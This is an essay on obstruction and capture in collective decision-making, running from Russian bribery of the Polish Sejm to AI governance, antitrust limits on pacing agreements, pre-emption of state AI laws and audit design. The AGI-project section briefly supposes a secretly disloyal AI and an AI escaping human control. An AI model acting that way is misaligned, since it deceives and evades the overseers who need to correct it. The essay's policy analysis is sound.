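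In a declaration at Potsdam in February 1720, Russia and Prussia promised each other to keep Poland out of the alliance and to preserve the Polish nobility's "liberties", chiefly the liberum veto, the election of kings and the limit on the size of the army. The Sejm session that winter ended without ratifying anything. Russia and Prussia included clauses on Polish affairs in further treaties for the next fifty years.

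Kosińska, in *Liberum veto jako narzędzie wpływu obcych mocarstw na sprawy Rzeczypospolitej*, describes how Russia obstructed the Sejm. In years when the Sejm met, Russia set aside about 20,000 rubles for bribes, as well as furs, gems and other gifts. It worked through paid agents in Poland, who held up debates or hired a deputy to break up the session, and this helped hide Russia's role.

The veto made this cheap. Suppose that 170 deputies sat in the Sejm and each would have sold his vote for 500 rubles. Russia could have bought 40 votes with its budget, far too few to defeat a bill under majority rule, but with the veto it needed only one. The king couldn't have known which deputy Russia would approach, so to protect a session by outbidding Russia, he would have had to pay all 170, which would have cost more than 85,000 rubles.

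Foreign powers could exploit divisions among the Poles, but bribes didn't always work, and a united Sejm was harder to break up. Russia's first known attempt to break up a session, in 1718, failed despite large bribes because the king and the deputies stood together. Russia then promised powerful nobles its support in their quarrels with the king, and the next three sessions failed. Russian and Prussian diplomats were unable to break up sessions in 1724 and 1726, and Perłakowski attributes the 1726 failure to poor cooperation between their envoys.

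### How much did the foreign powers matter?

Polish nobles also broke up sessions for reasons of their own. These examples come from Perłakowski's account:

| Session | Subject of dispute | Who worked to end the session |
|---|---|---|
| 1719–20 | Command of part of the army | Russian and Prussian envoys, helped by Polish commanders who had lost powers |
| 1744 | Reform of the army and taxes | Russia |
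| 1746 | Debating by candlelight | A leader of the Potocki family's faction |
| 1754 | Division of a great estate | The Czartoryski family, who had received part of the estate |
| 1762 | Whether a minister's son was really a noble | Stanisław Poniatowski, who became king two years later |

Kosińska considers several of the public disputes mere pretexts and says Russia and Prussia ensured that all but one session under Augustus III failed. Perłakowski gives more space to the rivalry between Polish families, but he thinks Russia's hostility was probably the main obstacle to reform between 1738 and 1748. Foreign bribery can't explain how the problem began, because half of the sessions under King John III Sobieski, who died in 1696, had already failed.

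Historians also disagree about the veto itself. In 1918 Władysław Konopczyński condemned it as a constitutional anomaly, and Polish schools taught that view for a century. Later historians have judged it less harshly. Lewandowska-Malec points out that kings weakened the state by dragging it into wars to benefit their own dynasties. Other defenders credit the veto with restraining royal power while much of Europe lived under absolute monarchs.

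Many nobles sincerely supported the veto, which they saw as the embodiment of a citizen's liberty (Reviews in History). It was also hard to replace. Lukowski, in *'Machines of Government'*, finds that eighteenth-century proposals to change or replace this simple rule were strikingly complex.

Russia supported the Polish veto only when it served Russian interests. When Polish reformers restricted the veto in the 1760s, Catherine II forced the Commonwealth to restore it by treaty. But when the deputy Tadeusz Reytan tried to stop the 1773 session that was to approve the first partition of the country, Russia demanded that the other deputies ignore his protest and threatened to abolish the state completely if they didn't.

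The treaties, the bribes and the restoration of the veto are strong evidence that Russia repeatedly and deliberately kept the Sejm from working. It is much less certain how many of the failed sessions would have succeeded without Russian interference. Austria profited from deadlock, but according to Kosińska, it welcomed the failures of 1730 and 1732 and apparently never worked to break up a session itself.

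### Letting a rule decay

A law can weaken without anyone amending it, so an actor that dislikes the law may only have to block updates. The political scientist Jacob Hacker (2004) called this *policy drift* in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*. He argued that opponents of American social programmes had mostly failed to abolish them, but had often stopped Congress from adapting them to new risks, such as less secure jobs and cuts to employer health insurance.

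Suppose two veto players must agree on any change to a law that requires five months of safety testing for AI models. One wants two months and the other wants six, so neither can change the law without making the other worse off. The law covers only models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power. As developers learn to train capable models with less computing power, more new models fall below that threshold, and the average testing time drops to four months, then three, then two.

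The player who prefers two months vetoes every update along the way and gets the policy it wants without winning a vote. If the average falls to one month, the player will accept an update, but to three months at most.

Until the average falls below two months, no update would benefit both players, so this isn't deadlock in the strict sense. It isn't necessarily capture either, since the player who blocks the updates may represent voters who want less testing. The blocking would be part of a pattern of capture if a company had bought that player's vetoes.

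The US minimum wage is a common example of drift. In 2007, Congress passed a law that raised it in steps to $7.25 an hour by July 2009. Congress had not raised it again by mid-2025, when consumer prices were about 50% higher than in 2009, so it had lost about a third of its purchasing power. In 2014, 54 senators voted to take up a bill to raise it to $10.10, but the Senate's rules required 60. Restaurant owners, who employ many low-paid workers, had lobbied against the increase.

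Opponents also had a serious argument, because the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the increase would eliminate about 500,000 jobs, though it would raise the pay of about 16.5 million workers. Many states also raised their own minimum wages, which limited the effect of the federal one.

A law can also become outdated through neglect. Hacker, Paul Pierson and Kathleen Thelen later defined drift more narrowly, as deliberately holding a rule in place while circumstances change its effects. A researcher who alleges drift must therefore find someone who saw the rule becoming less effective and blocked a workable update.

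### Many forums instead of one

Powerful states can also benefit when many separate bodies make the rules. *The Empire's New Clothes* (Benvenisti and Downs, 2007) argues that such states often keep international law fragmented on purpose. They prefer many narrow agreements to a few broad ones, give little independence to international officials and courts, and move to another forum when weaker states gain influence in the existing one.

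To see why this works, suppose three countries decide by majority. The weaker two are X and Y.

| | Effect on X | Effect on Y | Effect on the powerful country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal A | +5 | −1 | −2 |
| Proposal B | −1 | +5 | −2 |
| Both together | +4 | +4 | −4 |

If separate forums vote on the two proposals, each fails by two votes to one. If one forum votes on them as a package, the two weaker countries, X and Y, outvote the powerful one. X and Y could also promise to support each other's proposals in separate forums, but they would have to rely on trust. If the vote on A came a year before the vote on B, X could collect its 5 and then vote against B.

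Patent rules provide some evidence for the argument. In the 1980s the United States and other rich countries wanted stronger patent protection than developing countries would accept in the UN's intellectual property agency. They moved the issue to trade negotiations, which produced a strict agreement in 1994. In 2001 developing countries won a declaration that this agreement should not stop them from protecting public health. The United States then sought stricter patent terms in separate trade deals with individual countries.

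But the first of those moves combined issues instead of separating them. In trade talks, rich countries could offer access to their markets in return for patent protection. These countries chose whichever arrangement gave them the better bargain, so a state's reasons for changing forums matter more than how many forums exist.

Fragmentation can also happen without anyone planning it. In a 2006 study, the UN's International Law Commission linked it largely to specialisation. Trade experts write trade treaties and environmental lawyers write environmental ones, often without much thought for how the two will fit together.

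Weaker parties can also use extra forums to protect themselves. Legal scholar Laurence Helfer showed that developing countries and campaign groups took their objections to strict patent rules to bodies dealing with health, biodiversity and human rights. Supporters of the landmine treaty likewise needed to negotiate outside the forum where opponents could block them.

### Why has global AI governance stalled?

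Analysts disagree about whether mechanisms like these explain the lack of binding global rules on AI. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, attributes the deadlock mainly to conflicting interests. The United States can regulate its own companies whenever it likes, so it has no incentive to let a treaty constrain them. China can't accept inspections that would give outsiders access to its models' weights and training. Less powerful countries worry about losing access to advanced AI and have become less interested in strict rules.

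Wilkinson and colleagues also give dominant actors a large role. The United States and China together outspend the rest of the world on AI. Private companies, more than governments, increasingly control the most advanced models and the computing power behind them. In the EU, industry pressure and fear of an American backlash have helped shift attention from safety to competitiveness.

If the United States really has nothing to gain from a treaty, no treaty would benefit everyone, so this isn't a deadlock. But Wilkinson and colleagues also think a serious AI crisis could make governments cooperate. If governments would accept limits after a disaster, they would presumably have benefited from limits that prevented it. That suggests governments underestimate the danger or don't trust one another to keep an agreement, and in either case they could still share an interest in limits.

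Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, doubts that any agreement could satisfy all the major powers, though many proposals assume that a clever enough design would. He also thinks governments sincerely disagree about how much AI matters. When the United States proposed to sort countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips, he expected those in the lower tiers to bargain hard. He took their weak response as a sign that their diplomats hadn't understood what was at stake, although some may have bargained in private.

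Leicht thinks timing makes agreement even harder. A treaty takes years to negotiate, and a compromise that begins with deepfakes or copyright may fail once governments start to see AI as a matter of national security. He therefore expects narrow agreements after something has gone wrong. One precedent he cites is the naval treaty of 1922, which the great powers signed only after Britain could no longer afford the arms race and the United States had little need for more ships.

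The legal scholar Simon Chesterman puts more weight on companies. In Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, written while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, he argued that power over AI had moved from public to private hands and that "those with the greatest leverage to regulate AI have the least interest in doing ...". Academic institutions released most machine-learning models in 2014, but by 2022 industry released all but three of the dozens of important ones. He added that most governments feared strict rules would drive innovation elsewhere, and that global institutions were bad at solving collective action problems.

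Chesterman's account combines failures of agreement with capture. Governments face a coordination problem when each holds back from regulating for fear of losing companies to the others. Chesterman says that a company using a government as its proxy comes closer to capture. But private power has limits. He points out that China broke up some of its largest technology companies between 2020 and 2023, even though the campaign wiped trillions of dollars off their value. Companies are therefore powerful partly because other governments won't accept such losses to control them.

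The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* argues that fragmentation is not a failure. It predicts that the most important decisions will come from the places that use AI, such as banks, hospitals and city governments, whose needs differ. This is a good reason to let a hospital and a bank follow different rules. The argument is much weaker for dangers that cross borders, because a country with strict rules can still suffer from an accident in a country with lax ones. It also leaves open who gains from fragmentation. Large companies can cope with dozens of incompatible sets of rules more easily than small ones, so they may benefit even if nobody planned it.

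These accounts are more compatible than they first appear. The great powers' unwillingness to accept limits and their distrust of each other seem to best explain why there is no binding treaty. Company influence probably makes governments less willing, but Chesterman and Wilkinson and colleagues give better evidence that companies have power than that they used it to stop a particular agreement. Nobody seems to have published an AI equivalent of the Potsdam declaration, so the evidence for deliberate fragmentation is weak. In the autonomous-weapons talks, for instance, Russia and the United States mostly resisted openly, and they may simply want fewer limits than other governments do.

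### What 272 experts expected

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries how much harm they expected from 24 risks between 2025 and 2030. They used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study had three rounds in late 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

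Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. The highest level, "catastrophic", included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. They did this once assuming that governments and organisations would take no extra measures against AI risks, and once assuming that they would take pragmatic, cost-effective ones.

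| Risk | Chance of catastrophe without extra measures | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics (races between developers or states) | 16.6% | 7% |
| Governance failure | 14–17% | 5–10% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |

The experts expected practical measures to reduce the danger from races more than the danger from concentrated power. One expert called concentrated power perhaps the most persistent risk, because those who develop AI are often best placed to benefit from it and gain more power. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, 23.5% included power centralization, second only to weapons and cyberattacks.

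The study doesn't establish which risk is greatest. The 95% confidence intervals for competitive dynamics (12.0% to 21.6%) and power centralization (12.1% to 24.8%) largely overlap. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be unusually worried about it. Saeri and colleagues note that subject experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

The study also can't show whether failed agreement or capture is holding back AI rules, because its questions were about harm. "Power centralization" covers inequality and the unfair distribution of benefits as well as control by a few, so a high rating isn't a prediction of capture. But Saeri and colleagues suggest how the two families of failure could reinforce each other. Competition puts a careful developer at a disadvantage, which gives it a reason to press governments for weaker rules. Developers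 and governments, the groups that experts considered most responsible for preventing harm, could then both do less to prevent it.

### Obstruction or honest disagreement?

A case is mixed when the other actors would have had trouble agreeing even without the dominant actor, and the dominant actor would have worked to stop the result even if they had agreed. The Sejm's failures in the eighteenth century fit this description. Polish families broke up sessions for their own ends, and Russia tried to break up the session of 1718, when the king and the deputies were united.

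An actor that profits from deadlock has captured the process only if it helped cause the deadlock. Austria was pleased when the Polish Sejm failed, but if it did nothing to cause the failure, it was only lucky. A government also isn't engaging in capture when it openly uses its own veto to protect its own citizens, even if this infuriates everyone else. It would be capture if the government repeatedly bribed other countries' representatives to block an agreement.

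An actor's behaviour can help to show whether its objections are honest:

| What happens | An honest objector usually | An obstructer usually |
|---|---|---|
| Others accept its demand | Moves towards agreement | Finds a new objection |
| Others offer to go ahead without it | Lets them, unless their plan would harm it | Tries to stop them anyway |
| Its principle becomes inconvenient | Sticks to the principle | Drops it, as Russia did in 1773 |
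| It sends private instructions to its negotiators | Asks for better terms | Asks for failure on any terms |

Only the last of these signs is close to proof. An honest government may have several objections and raise them one at a time, or it may change its mind after an election. Repeated new objections are stronger evidence of obstruction than a single one. Suppose that 20% of hold-outs are obstructers, and that after winning a concession, 80% of obstructers raise a new objection, compared with 30% of honest objectors. One new objection raises the chance that a hold-out is an obstructer from 20% to 40%. If each new objection is independent of the last, a second raises it to 64% and a third to 83%.

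Private instructions are much better evidence, but they may stay secret for a long time. Historians have long known the text of some of the treaties in which Russia and Prussia promised to preserve the Polish veto. But Kordel notes that Polish historians could not use the Russian foreign-policy archive in Moscow until 1992, almost two centuries after the Commonwealth disappeared, and that its documents have thoroughly changed their understanding of several parts of this history.

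## Do the remedies for one failure make the other more likely?

A rule that makes decisions easier to reach also makes it easier for some members to use those decisions to harm the rest. Majority rule would have made it much harder for Russia to block the Polish parliament, but it would also have let 86 of 170 deputies pass a law that ruined the other 84.

### How many members should have to agree?

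In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, Buchanan and Tullock compare two burdens a group member can expect. The first is possible harm from other members' decisions. It falls as more members have to consent, and reaches zero under unanimity because nobody would agree to be harmed. The second is the time and effort of reaching a decision, which rises with the number of consents required, most steeply near unanimity. The best decision rule minimizes the sum of the two burdens.

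Suppose a group has ten members and k of them must agree. Let the imposed costs be 2(10 − k)² and the decision costs k².

| Members who must agree | Imposed costs | Decision costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 162 | 1 | 163 |
| 3 | 98 | 9 | 107 |
| 5 | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| 6 | 32 | 36 | 68 |
| 7 | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| 8 | 8 | 64 | 72 |
| 9 | 2 | 81 | 83 |
| 10 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The best rule is seven out of ten. It rises to nine if the imposed costs quadruple and falls to three if the decision costs quadruple. If both quadruple, it stays at seven, because only their ratio matters.

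The model can also help a person decide whether the group should have a power at all. Suppose each member would lose 80 if everyone were free to act alone. Collective decisions would then be an improvement only if the rule required five to eight members to agree. Someone could sensibly give a power to a body that needs seven votes to decide and refuse it to one that needs three or ten.

A bare majority of six does almost as well as seven here, but Buchanan and Tullock saw nothing special about majority rule. They expected people to want several rules, with stricter ones for decisions that could take away someone's property.

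### What the curves leave out

Buchanan and Tullock's cost of deciding includes the value of bargains that members never make. But delay can also harm people outside the group, or do more damage the longer it lasts. Suppose each extra consent takes a month to get, and each month of delay does 5 units of harm. Adding 5k to the total, where k is the number of consents required, lowers the best rule from seven consents to six.

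With AI, the effect of a voting rule also depends on what is allowed while the group is undecided. If seven of ten governments must agree to limit training, any four can keep the race going by holding out. If the same majority is needed to approve each more powerful model, any four can block the model.

The model also assumes that members don't know which side they will be on in future votes. Buchanan and Tullock admit that the model has little relevance to a society divided into fixed groups, one of which starts with a clear advantage. If seven of the ten members always vote together, a rule requiring seven votes doesn't protect the other three, because nobody needs their votes until the threshold reaches eight. The United States and the largest AI developers already know that they are likely to be the strongest party under any rule, so they have little reason to choose a rule that suits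 an average member.

Finally, the curves leave out who writes the proposals. If three different drafts could each win seven votes, whoever decides which one to put forward chooses the outcome alone.

### One Western AGI project or several?

Some people want to merge Western efforts to build AGI into one project, partly to stop companies from racing each other. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, examines how this would affect racing, security and the concentration of power. Their best guess is that merging would do more harm than good, though they are very uncertain.

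A single project would have no Western rivals to race, though its own teams might still compete. Regulation could instead restrain several projects without merging them. Merging would also remove a reason for companies to expose each other's failings. The effect on China is harder to predict. Pooling all the West's computing power could lengthen the American lead, which would give the United States more time to pause later. But China might pool its own resources in response, and politicians who had justified the project as a way to beat China might find a pause hard to defend.

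A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more government help with security, but it would also be a more tempting target. Critics of Hadshar and Davidson reply that with several projects, a thief needs to break into only one. Suppose there are four, each with an independent 10% chance of having its model stolen. The chance that at least one model is stolen is 34%, so a single project would be safer even if its greater value to spies tripled its risk to 30%. This assumes that all four have equally valuable secrets, which may not be true if one is well ahead.

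Hadshar and Davidson worry most about the concentration of power. Rival developers have the expertise to detect a secretly disloyal AI system and a commercial reason to reveal it. They also have to sell their best systems to keep up with one another, which gives everyone else access to advanced AI. A single project would face neither pressure. Its founders could build in checks and balances, but Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop the project from ignoring those checks once it had enormous power.

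Another reply is that each project is a separate chance of building an AI that escapes human control. If five projects each have an independent 4% chance, the chance that at least one of them builds such an AI is about 18%. Merging the projects would help less if they all used the same methods, because they would then tend to fail together.

Concentrated human power also matters less if humans lose control of the AI altogether. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of disaster from AI with the wrong goals below 10%, lower than many others do, and say they haven't modelled how to weigh it against the risk of dictatorship. Suppose merging would cut the chance of losing control from 8% to 5% but raise the chance of dictatorship from 2% to 6%. Merging would be a mistake if the two outcomes were equally bad, but worthwhile if losing control were twice as bad.

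Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, is more favourable to a joint project. He argues that a partnership between the United States, its allies and companies could be more legitimate, more secure and less open to misuse than a project run by one country or by large technology companies. The two sides disagree partly because they compare a joint project with different alternatives. Belfield expects training to become so expensive that only the richest companies and states can afford it, so his alternatives are also huge projects. Hadshar and Davidson compare a single project with several companies under reasonably good regulation.

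In Buchanan and Tullock's terms, several unregulated projects are like the town where any resident can order roadwork, and a single project is like the road commissioner. The analogy leaves out the risk that a single project might use its position to take control, which a road commissioner can't do.

Hadshar and Davidson think how projects are set up matters more than how many there are. The law could limit a single project to the first stage of training and to safety tests, and require it to share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would keep some competition. If there were several projects, each could be required to get approval from a central body before training a much more capable model, which would give that body a veto over the most dangerous step.

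### May rival developers agree to slow down?

If competing AI developers merged, they would no longer be racing each other. They could also stay separate and agree to slow down, but antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat a coordinated slowdown as an agreement to restrict output or innovation, and that existing legal protections for joint research only partly cover such a slowdown.

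In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. He asked for a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law for certain safety conversations. According to the Los Angeles Times, Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption or new legislation.

Six days after Amodei's essay, four AI chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of customers across the country. They claimed that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement through their public statements, and that slower progress would make subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs object to "collective restraint" but don't mind if a company slows down alone for safety.

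That distinction makes sense for an ordinary cartel. Companies that agree to raise prices are also in a prisoner's dilemma, and their customers benefit when one of them breaks the agreement. But if a careful AI developer would lose its customers to a careless one, telling each company to act alone may mean that none slows down.

The same agreement can also help the public and hurt subscribers. Suppose a six-month delay costs subscribers $3 billion and lowers the chance of a $100 billion accident by five percentage points. The expected saving is $5 billion, so the delay is worthwhile. If the companies delay models that pose little danger, subscribers still lose $3 billion and the public gains almost nothing. The companies would have an incentive to describe both delays as safety measures.

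Many people therefore distrusted the request for a waiver. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an antitrust exemption. He thought they were asking for barriers that would protect them from new competitors. Aidan Gomez of Cohere, a smaller developer, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request "a ruse" but also suggested a way to structure safety talks.

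Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but saw value in official guidance. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes one who said industries have long used safety as cover for standards that restrict competition. Another preferred guidance because agencies can change it more easily than Congress can change a law. The Chamber chose the experts, so their answers may not represent the profession.

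One expert raised the deeper problem that courts may not be allowed to weigh safety against lost competition at all. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The association argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court rejected that defence. If judges apply the same reasoning to AI, the $5 billion in the example above might not count in the developers' favour.

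Guidance would help with some kinds of cooperation more than others. In 2014 the antitrust agencies said that companies could usually share technical information about cyberattacks. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* presents this as a useful model for sharing information about AI threats, but notes that the 2014 guidance doesn't settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. The Justice Department can also review a proposed agreement in advance and say whether it intends to sue, but subscribers could still bring their own case.

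So Altman may be right that companies can start talking about safety without a waiver, and Amodei may be right that they need government help to agree on a slowdown. The agreed capability limits that OpenAI later proposed would probably need that help too. Congress could avoid the antitrust problem by imposing the same limits on every developer, but Ferguson's worry would remain if the largest developers had helped choose the limits.

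### Should federal law replace state AI laws?

*Pre-emption* means that federal law overrides state law on the same subject. Its supporters say it cures fragmentation. The trade association CCIA counted 1,134 AI bills introduced in the states in 2025, of which 131 became law. CCIA's head, Matt Schruers, cites laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they may collect or keep to do so. He argues that small businesses suffer most from such conflicts (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

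Critics see pre-emption as a gift to industry, especially if a weak federal rule replaces stronger state ones. The privacy group EPIC has opposed each federal attempt so far. These dates come mainly from Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026):

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | The Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill |
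| December 2025 | President Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband money |
| March 2026 | The White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" |
| May 2026 | Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with one based on giving notice |
| July 2026 | The FTC proposed a statement that federal law already overrides some state AI laws, and two House members introduced the FRONTIER Act |
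| November 2026 | One of them, the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed that the act should override only weaker state laws |

At the start of December 2026, Congress had still not passed any law that broadly overrides state AI rules. The FRONTIER Act, which would cover developers of the largest models, would originally have stopped states from adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Trahan's revision would make the federal rules a floor, which states could exceed. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, note that her Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the change. The Democrats who take control of Congress in January are also fragmented. Some incoming committee leaders oppose a special AI committee because it would take work away from their own committees.

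Many separate laws can protect the public from capture but also expose companies to bad rules. Suppose ten states are considering strong safety rules, and any developer that faces one in a large state will follow it everywhere. If the industry has an independent 80% chance of weakening each state's rule, its chance of weakening all ten is only 11%. If one federal law replaces them, the industry has to weaken only that law, so its chance rises to 80%. But if each state has a 10% chance of passing a badly designed rule, the chance that at least one does is 65%, compared with 10% for Congress alone. A floor would leave companies about as exposed to bad state rules as they are now, which helps explain why it doesn't satisfy Schruers, who wants one national standard.

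The state figures are oversimplified, because the same trade associations lobby everywhere and states copy one another's bills. The actual record is also mixed. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 after the trade association CCIA asked him to veto it. Colorado weakened its AI law while the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI were suing over it, before any court had ruled. The lawsuits can't be the whole explanation, because the governor had already expressed doubts about the law when he signed it in 2024.

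The cost of fragmentation is uncertain too. CCIA estimated that pre-emption would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate relies on CCIA's own assumptions.

### Can a design reduce both risks?

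Raising or lowering the number of consents required usually reduces one danger but increases the other. Reducing one of the costs directly can ease both dangers. A constitution that requires laws to treat everyone alike, for instance, makes it harder for a majority to single out a victim. If this halves the imposed costs in the example above to (10 − k)², the best rule falls from seven consents to five, and the total cost falls from 67 to 50.

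**Qualified majorities** require more than half the votes but fewer than all of them. *The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter of Buchanan and Tullock's book, gives the example of towns where four-fifths of nearby property owners must approve a change in land use. If each of 20 owners has an independent 5% chance of refusing, the chance that all 20 agree is 36%, but the chance that at least 16 agree is more than 99%. The four-fifths rule prevents most hold-outs while still letting five or more of the 20 owners block a change.

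The threshold can still be too high if people vote in blocs. California's legislature used to need a two-thirds vote to pass a budget and often missed its deadline. In 2009 one Republican senator, Abel Maldonado, cast a deciding vote after the legislature agreed to put his plan for open primaries on the ballot. The next year's budget was about 100 days late. Voters then lowered the threshold to a simple majority, and for the next decade the state had a budget in place by the start of each financial year. The same reform stopped legislators' pay when the budget was late, and the state's finances soon improved, so the lower threshold may not be the only reason budgets came on time. Tax increases still needed two-thirds, which limited what the majority could impose.

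**Expiry dates** let a group give someone power now and reconsider later. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes a coalition in which the United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the nine founding countries. The treaty would be temporary, with a permanent one due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The author calls the idea tentative and has since become more doubtful about it.

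The model for this plan is Intelsat, an international organisation that built a satellite communications network. Its temporary agreement of 1964 gave the American company Comsat about 61% of the votes. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped any member's share at 40%. The members negotiated for longer than planned, but Comsat gave up its majority.

That is encouraging evidence for expiry dates, but they work only if the other parties can still enforce them when the time comes. Comsat needed other countries to use and help pay for its satellites. A government that controlled AGI for five years might no longer need its partners, and might be able to ignore the treaty.

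It also has to suit how quickly the technology changes. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes an early version of the FRONTIER Act that would have overridden some state laws for three years. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

**Independent verification** can help both rivals who distrust one another and regulators who rely on a company's own data, but much depends on who chooses and pays the inspectors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment with 473 plants. At some of them, auditors were randomly assigned and received a fixed fee from a central fund, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The randomly assigned auditors were about 80% less likely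 to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's, and cites bank supervision as a precedent. But a bank can withhold information even from examiners who work on site. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on a set of trades even though roughly 65 federal examiners worked at the bank. Senate investigators later found that the bank had kept important information about the trades from its regulator.

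*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators and that a law should require them. In September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls and audits, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. As long as the arrangement is voluntary, a company can choose evaluators it likes or end their access, and the Gujarat experiment suggests that this could affect what they report.

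**Overlapping authorities** make capture harder because a company has to influence more than one regulator. American mortgage lending provides some evidence. In 2004 the federal agency that supervises national banks exempted them from state laws against predatory loans. Marco Di Maggio, Amir Kermani and Sanket Korgaonkar (2019) found that national banks then made more loans with risky terms, such as penalties for early repayment, in states that had restricted those terms. Some competing lenders that still had to obey state law responded by offering riskier loans too, so removing the second regulator weakened protection even for their borrowers.

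But overlap protects the public only when a company must satisfy both regulators. If it can choose between them, each has a reason to be lenient to attract its business. Countrywide, one of the largest American mortgage lenders, switched to a federal regulator with a more lenient reputation in 2007, shortly before the mortgage market collapsed.

The National Governors Association has proposed dividing AI regulation by subject. According to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*, Washington would oversee national and international risks, and states could still govern the use of AI in areas they already regulate. This would reduce contradictory rules and stop companies from choosing their regulator. But if the division were strict, a company would again have only one regulator to capture on each subject.
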